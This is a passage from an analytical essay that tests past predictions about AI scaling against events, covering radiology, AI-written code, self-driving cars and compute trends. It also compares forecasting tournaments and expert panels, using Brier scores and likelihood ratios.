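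| The era of ever more parameters is ending (Altman) | April 2023 | Pretraining | Mostly right |
| Results from scaling pretraining have plateaued (Sutskever, as reported) | November 2024 | Pretraining | Roughly right for 2024–2025; doubtful since loss fell faster in 2026 |
| Pretraining as we know it will end (Sutskever) | December 2024 | Pretraining | Open: no date, vague wording |
| It is too early to declare larger models dead (Narayanan) | December 2024 | Pretraining | Right |
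| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI (76% in the AAAI survey) | March 2025 | Human-level intelligence | Open |
| Systems that learn from experience will overtake language models (Sutton) | September 2025 | Human-level intelligence | Open |
| Scaling will keep bringing improvements (Sutskever) | November 2025 | Overall progress | Right so far |
| Something important will still be missing (Sutskever) | November 2025 | Human-level intelligence | Open |
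| Language models will never reach common sense and planning (LeCun) | 2022–2026 | Human-level intelligence | Open |

### Work that no computer can check

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that models have improved quickly but unevenly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep rising fast, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, even one of the Riemann hypothesis, or run a program against its tests, but it can't easily check whether a research question was worth asking or a business plan is wise.

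There is a good reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and a faulty grader limits what a model can gain from it. The same is true of trying many answers and keeping one that passes. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 10% of its attempts, and the checker passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. The chance that the first answer to pass is really right is

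$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90\times0.05} \approx 69\%$$

More attempts can't raise this number. On a harder problem, which the model gets right only 1% of the time, the number falls to about 17%. Narayanan and colleagues reported in 2024 that even slightly imperfect checkers could make performance on programming tasks peak after about ten attempts and then decline. In open-ended work, the checker is usually another model or a tired human reader, and both make more mistakes than software tests.

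This reply also weakens the main evidence against a stall. The Epoch Capabilities Index is built from benchmarks, and nearly all benchmarks have an answer key, so a score of 174 is good evidence about checkable tasks but much weaker evidence about everything else. The same is true of the ARC puzzles and games.

Kapoor and colleagues point to a direct test of open-ended work. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave leading AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers on their results. The original researchers reviewed the papers and rejected both.

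Two papers are a very small sample, and good conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. The reviewers had also worked on the same questions for months, which may have made them hard to please. A single test also can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take scores on both kinds of task from several years. Other evidence is mixed. Reasoning training did little for models' fiction but seems to have improved some models' other creative answers, so part of what models learn from checkable problems may carry over.

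The sceptics have also changed what they doubt. In 2022 Marcus doubted that larger networks would learn to reason reliably. By July 2026, the doubt in Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* was mainly about consequences. Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because people and organisations take time to change. That may well be true, but it is a forecast about the economy and has no bearing on whether an earlier forecast about what models could do was right.

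The claim about open-ended tasks can still be tested, because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with each new generation of models. If expert reviewers are still rejecting the agents' papers after another two or three years of rising benchmark scores, more compute and more checkable problems probably don't close the gap. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the sceptics will lose their best remaining evidence about capability.

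## Claims that promised too much from scale

Believers in deep learning also made forecasts that failed, mostly because they expected too much too soon. Sutskever gave no date for the success he called "guaranteed", but other optimists named a year, so their forecasts can be judged by the same standard as those of Marcus and LeCun.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would do better than they did. He allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

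Gans distinguishes between Hinton's forecast that AI would take over diagnosis from scans and his advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators would behave.

The advice was bad. The number of American radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, rose 17% from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). A Yale group cited in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* counted 12% more practising radiologists in 2022 than in 2010, which only just kept pace with the population. The best-known figure comes from The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), which reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton spoke. That is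 far above the national rate, so it is not typical of the profession. Pay is a better sign of shortage. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year.

Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defence fits his forecast better than his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals still need new radiologists if a machine takes over only part of their work.

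Even as a claim about images alone, the forecast had not come true after five years. By 2021 researchers had built programs that beat radiologists at particular tasks in the laboratory. In 2017 one of them, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of specialists. But most such programs look for a single finding in a single type of image, as Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Their accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

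General-purpose models were still far behind radiologists in September 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

The gap then narrowed quickly. The second version of the test, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating with each diagnosis. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost level with the radiologists, and the models mostly fell short in judging when they were likely to be wrong.

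Specialised systems have gone further. *RADAR*, which learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them, matches experts across 146 kinds of finding, according to its developers. In September 2026 the company Vara received European certification for a system that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

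Knowable Magazine (2026) says Hinton was prescient because AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. That is true of some findings, but he had said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and across the whole range of scans it had not clearly done so even after ten years. His forecast was wrong at five years and narrowly wrong at ten. In 2025 he replaced it with a milder one, which AuntMinnie also reports, that AI and a radiologist together would interpret most medical images, but the 2016 forecast is still the one to score.

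### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure, so companies still employing programmers is not evidence against his forecast.

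He did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant all professional code, the forecast failed. In October 2025, a month after the later deadline, Google told investors that AI was generating nearly half of its code. Google builds some of the best coding models and has strong reasons to use them, so the share across all companies was almost certainly below 90%.

If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, he was about right. He said that same month that the figure was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Outsiders have only his word for this, and the share depends on whether one counts code before or after people edit it. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, which Amodei knew best, so the forecast came true there first, at least roughly.

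In an answer about jobs across the economy, "the code" most naturally means code in general. The forecast was wrong on that reading, but the narrow version came true more or less on time. The twelve-month forecast was also wrong for code in general, though he said only that it "may" happen.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei's larger forecast is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from an essay he published in October 2024. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that this would involve models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any work a person can do remotely on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. He excluded work in the physical world.

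Amodei's date has varied. In November 2024 he told Fridman that extrapolation pointed to 2026 or 2027. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. But at the Council on Foreign Relations that month, Amodei said two, three or "maybe four" years, which extends the deadline to March 2029, and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. He granted that the technology might stop improving within months, and that people would then laugh at him for ten years.

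As of December 2026, nobody has shown that a publicly known system meets the whole description. Models have outperformed most prize-winning mathematicians on some problems, so the forecast looks much less wild than it did in 2024. But the forecast covers all remote work, and models are less convincing at choosing and carrying out open-ended research, as the two rejected papers in Kirgis's test suggest. The early end of the range, 2026, has nearly passed, but 2027 remains possible. Assuming a probability of 75% and a deadline of March 2029, Amodei's Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

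### Self-driving cars by 2019

Chris Urmson was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon before he led Google's self-driving car project. In a TED talk in March 2015, he said that his eldest son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was as much a goal as a forecast, but it had a clear date, the autumn of 2019.

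Urmson's team missed its target. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, almost always with a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened a service without safety drivers to the general public there, but nowhere else. By the spring of 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, though only in a few cities.

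Urmson corrected himself long before the deadline. In March 2016 he said the technology might take from three to thirty years, depending on the place and the weather, and that forecast has been much more accurate.

Part of the difficulty was how reliable a car has to be. Americans suffer about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. If a driverless fleet has the same death rate r, its chance of covering m miles without a death is

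$$P = e^{-rm}$$

In 2016, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Google's cars had driven about a million miles by the middle of 2015. Normal Tech points out that engineers in most fields expect to need five or ten years to turn a working prototype into a product, but that many deep-learning researchers learned their trade in advertising and recommendations, where mistakes do little harm.

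This case is weaker evidence about scale than the others. Google's cars depended on detailed maps, laser sensors and a lot of hand-written software, and Urmson did not claim that larger networks would solve the problem.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

"AI and Compute", which Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018, went wrong in a different way. It mainly measured past growth. They estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017, and found that compute in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. They cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it might well continue for some time.

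It had already begun to slow. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published a study of 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, and about ten months for the largest models since 2015. The difference sounds small, but it compounds. Over 60 months,

$$2^{60/3.4} \approx 205{,}000 \qquad 2^{60/6} = 1{,}024$$

If the 300,000-fold figure is right, AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Five years of the faster growth would have led to a run of about 3 × 10^28 operations by late 2022, about 60 times as much as Grok 4 used in 2025. The largest model trained by late 2022 was probably GPT-4, at around 2 × 10^25, so compute had grown about 130-fold, doubling every eight or nine months. Even the six-month rate would have been too high starting from AlphaGo Zero, because it was exceptionally large for its time.

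Much of the error comes from the choice of systems. The trend line runs from AlexNet, which used two graphics cards, to a program that used a large share of Google's specialised chips, so it also reflects a one-time increase in how much companies were willing to spend on a single run.

Anyone who relied on the 3.4-month figure would have greatly overestimated the cost of training. Suppose a training run cost $10 million in 2018 and a dollar bought 40% more computation each year. After five years, the largest run would cost about $380 billion at the faster rate and $1.9 billion at the slower one. The mistaken figure could support a forecast of explosive progress, but some people at the time did this kind of arithmetic and concluded that growth would soon have to stop, and that AI would enter a long slump unless human-level systems came first.

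Extrapolating the compute trend could also have made forecasts of loss far too optimistic, even with the right scaling law. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a 205,000-fold increase in compute reduces loss by 46%, while a 1,024-fold increase reduces it by 29%. But models improved a great deal on much less compute than the trend implied, so people who doubted progress because the growth in compute was unaffordable were also wrong.

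Amodei may still overestimate how fast spending on models is growing. In March 2025 he said that the amount the industry was willing to spend on a model was rising "something like 10X a year", while Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. He may have been thinking of total spending at the fastest-growing companies.

### Right about capability, wrong about adoption?

Defenders of the optimists often say that they were right about what AI could do and wrong only about how fast people would use it. Radiology seems to be the ideal example. In a 2012 study that Works in Progress cites, radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. A reader objected that the total included meals, and procedures that many radiologists never perform, so the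 share for a typical radiologist is probably higher. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

Cheaper readings may also lead doctors to order more scans. If AI did all the interpretation and nothing else changed, the same radiologists could handle about 56% more cases (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). Imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, when American hospitals switched from film to digital images. Another increase of that size would be enough to keep every radiologist busy.

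These are good reasons to expect radiologists to keep their jobs even if software can read scans. But Hinton was not only wrong about adoption; he also expected the capability too soon. GPT-5 got 30% of hard cases right when radiologists got 83%, and payment rules can't explain that gap.

The explanation also depends on what counts as capability. If beating doctors on a curated set of images counts, every later disappointment looks like slow adoption. It is fairer to ask whether the system could do the whole task in ordinary conditions by the stated date. A program that fails on another hospital's scanner, or a car that needs a person at the wheel, can't yet do the whole task.

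| Forecast | Could AI do the task by the deadline? | Did slow adoption matter? | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning outdoes radiologists by 2021 (Hinton) | No, except for a few findings | Yes, for jobs | Partly |
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei) | Apparently, at a few companies | Yes | Mostly |
| Country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027 (Amodei) | Not shown so far | Too early to tell | Open |
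| No need for a driving licence by late 2019 (Urmson) | No | Little | No |
| Training compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months (as extrapolated from OpenAI) | Not a claim about ability | No | No |

Code is the clearest example of adoption lagging behind capability, because everyone had access to the same models but some companies used them far more than others. However, Anthropic's programmers may have had work that suited the models unusually well. Adoption can also outpace forecasts, as AI revenue did after a 2025 survey of experts, so adding a fixed delay to every technical prediction would be a mistake.

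### Money and reputation

Company heads have a financial incentive to promise a lot. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and Amodei is reportedly worth $7 billion, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO's recent comments about the specialty* (2026). Investors pay that much only if they expect much better models soon. Urmson had a similar incentive, since he was leading an expensive project with no revenue. He later co-founded a self-driving truck company.

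Financial interest does not fully explain these errors. Hinton was working for Google in 2016, but he left in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, and in 2025 he still held that he had been right about the direction. Another reason, according to Normal Tech, is that deep-learning researchers tend to treat experts in other fields as data labellers and rarely learn what those experts' jobs involve. A researcher who sees radiology as a set of labelled images will expect AI to master it as quickly as it mastered ImageNet.

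Amodei's position may have misled him in a similar way. He saw Claude take over the programming at Anthropic, which was full of people who knew how to use it, and he seems to have assumed that everyone else would follow a few months later. Insiders' forecasts are valuable because insiders see new abilities first, but their workplaces don't represent the wider economy well.

Critics also have a stake in the debate. LeCun needs investors who believe that language models are the wrong approach. Marcus has founded two AI companies, sold one of them to Uber in 2016, and writes books and a newsletter for readers who want criticism of the industry. Gans admits that he nervously checked whether his own book had repeated Hinton's forecast. He wrote "Now I can gloat" after finding that it had predicted continuing roles for people.

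After Amodei commented on radiology in 2026, a Texas radiologist named White objected that the most technical part of the job had not meaningfully changed. White has a livelihood to defend but also knows the work firsthand, and the second version of the *Radiology's Last Exam* test gives the objection some support.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are easier to trust. François Chollet said that progress on ARC-AGI-3 had been twice as fast as he had predicted, though he had good reason to understate it. He has co-founded a company that pursues an alternative to ordinary deep learning, and his reputation rests partly on tests that large models failed.

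## How forecasting tournaments compare

Most of the forecasters discussed so far chose what to predict and how precisely to say it. In a forecasting tournament, all participants give probabilities for the same questions by the same date, and the organisers score every answer.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known early study of this kind from the 1980s to 2003 and published it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who earned a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and promised them anonymity. For a typical question, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock collected about 82,000 of these probabilities.

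On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gives every outcome a one-third chance. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Simple rules, such as assuming the recent trend would continue, were more accurate than the experts, and formal statistical models were more accurate still. Specialists were hardly better at predicting events in their own subject than well-read people from other fields.

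Tetlock also found that the experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones. He attributed this to how they thought. Experts he called hedgehogs explained most events through one big idea and were very confident in it, while those he called foxes drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, but the media may have chosen hedgehogs because they make livelier guests.

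The best-known commentators on scaling became well known partly the way political pundits do, by having a big idea. "Scale is enough" and "scale will never be enough" both make better interviews than a list of probabilities. But Sutskever and Amodei had seen unreleased models and were choosing how much compute to buy, whereas political pundits seldom have private information about the events they forecast or influence over them. The link between fame and inaccuracy may therefore be weaker in AI, and it is hard to test because few famous researchers give probabilities.

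### What made superforecasters better

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, began a four-year tournament with about 500 questions on world events, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of several thousand volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. The team beat IARPA's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the competing university teams.

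The project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year, called them superforecasters and had them work together. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, compared with the about 2% that would have if their success had been luck.

Mellers and Tetlock also ran randomised experiments to find out what made forecasts more accurate. An hour of training in probability improved accuracy by about 10%, and people who worked in teams did better than people who worked alone. Superforecasters scored well on tests of reasoning, but their habits mattered more. They began with how often similar events had happened, adjusted that figure for the case at hand, looked for reasons they might be wrong, and revised their forecasts often in small steps.

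The project gained further accuracy by combining forecasts and then making the average more extreme:

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

Here p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its typical member.

### A test that everyone underestimated

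These methods work best where the past is a good guide. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, tried them on AI in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had helped create. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it.

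The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score just over 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which the company announced on the day the question closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too high, but AI would still have reached the score forecast for 2025 three years early.

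The forecasters also predicted that the best model would score 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, but it scored about 68%. They slightly underestimated progress at understanding video and overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the model.

Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which explains part of the miss. Steinhardt separately bought a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record. Samotsvety had no such limit, but still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. The precedent of LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, might have helped, since the best score on it had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication.

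In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of what he expected. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but missed badly on MMLU again.

He had also written down his reasons, which allows an unusually direct test of his beliefs about scale. He correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models. On MATH he identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also train on more text. He came close to the result for mostly the right reasons, though two questions are too few to establish forecasting skill.

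Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned there. The participants overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto cautions that some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, so the overestimate of computing power is weak evidence about the compute behind language models.

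### Superforecasters against AI experts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared forecasts by superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 people 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred, including one on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

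| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups did badly. If these figures are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

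The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. If one forecaster gave an event 20% and another gave it 10%, the event was twice as likely on the first forecaster's view, so it counts two to one in that forecaster's favour. For independent events, the ratios multiply:

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Someone who started with no opinion about which group understood AI better would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1 (64.6 using the unrounded ratios).

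But the four results are far from independent. The same language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading, for much the same reasons, so a forecaster who misjudged the general pace would be wrong on all four. Anyone who had seen the first three results come true would surely have raised the odds of the fourth. Multiplying each group's probabilities together ignores this and gives absurdly low odds for the whole set, 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters.

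At the other extreme, suppose an olympiad gold could not happen without the other three results. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold alone, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, so the evidence would favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is between 3.7 and 65, probably much nearer 3.7, because the four results are little more than one surprise about how fast AI would progress.

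Part of the gap may also have come from differences in information rather than judgement. Many superforecasters gave their first answers without knowing about Minerva, and as a group they put a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts in the second round but stayed below the experts.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The climate questions help explain why the experts' advantage disappeared. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

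Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, Tetlock had found the same thing twenty years earlier, and anyone who claims to foresee the effects of scale should at least be able to beat these rules.

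### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the olympiad

Two well-known writers on AI risk had also estimated the probability of the same olympiad result. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a question they expected to disagree on and chose the olympiad. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

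In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores, which is evidence for Yudkowsky's view by a ratio of at least two to one. Christiano had agreed in advance that this result would count as one bit of evidence, which is the same two-to-one ratio. He had also said it would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%.

Christiano did better on a related forecast. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the exam, and neither company's model solved it. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold, which was closer than the forecasts of Christiano, the XPT experts and especially the superforecasters, but all of them expected AI not to win gold.

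### The 2025 AI Digest survey

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of surprises to learn from. The website AI Digest then asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people who worked on or studied AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the sample leaned heavily towards people who expected fast progress.

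| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 matches a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
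| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which gave later respondents a much better starting point. The FrontierMath record, for example, rose from 2% to 24%. But the respondents still had to predict the rest of the year, and they did far better than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2021.

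Respondents were worse at predicting what would happen outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

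By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised it. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over the year as those who expected them later.

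### The panel that forecasts every month

The largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include heavily cited computer scientists, economists, staff of the leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most participants give reasons as well as numbers, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

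One early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 30% or less for 2040 and another quarter giving 81% or more.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had released a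 solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, that September.

If the forecasts are judged by what AI can do, LEAP's experts expected much slower progress than occurred. Their 60% forecast for 2040 looks respectable, with a Brier score of 0.16, but their 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81. Many of the low forecasters also gave reasons that later events contradicted. Murphy and colleagues quote a mathematician who wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed incapable of creative mathematics on this level. Others thought it would take an entirely new kind of system. These claims about the limits of scaled-up language models turned out to be wrong within about fifteen months.

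However, the forecast for 2027 will probably prove excellent because of how LEAP worded the question, which requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read the institute's rules and found that it accepts a solution no sooner than two years after publication in a suitable outlet, and only if mathematicians generally agree with it. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this let him go as low as 2% for 2027, while giving 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

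A proof announced in late 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before late 2028. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the experts' 10% will score 0.01 and Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004, even though AI had done what the question was meant to measure. The 2030 question is uncertain too. The institute took about seven years to decide on the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that people had solved before. Alpöge also released code but no conventional paper (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026), so the two years may not have begun. Someone using LEAP's record to judge views on scaling should therefore publish two scores, as with "cannot reason", one based on the mathematics AI did and one based on the question's exact wording.

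Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's experts predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a few more solutions could raise the score sharply. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

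In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

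The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2028. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so the figures did not have to be consistent, but the experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply.

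In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared a wider range of forecasts with events up to October 2026. The clearest miss in his comparison was on FrontierMath, where LEAP's median expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

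Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months. That fits Amodei's forecast about code reasonably well. But Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he was not a neutral judge. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

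Superforecasters may even have underestimated how soon AI would beat them at forecasting. In a LEAP survey, their median date for AI beating them on ForecastBench, a standing forecasting contest between AI models and people, was 2028. Good Judgment objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably drawn level. The 2028 forecast is still open, because it was for AI to beat superforecasters rather than match them.

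### Disputes over wording

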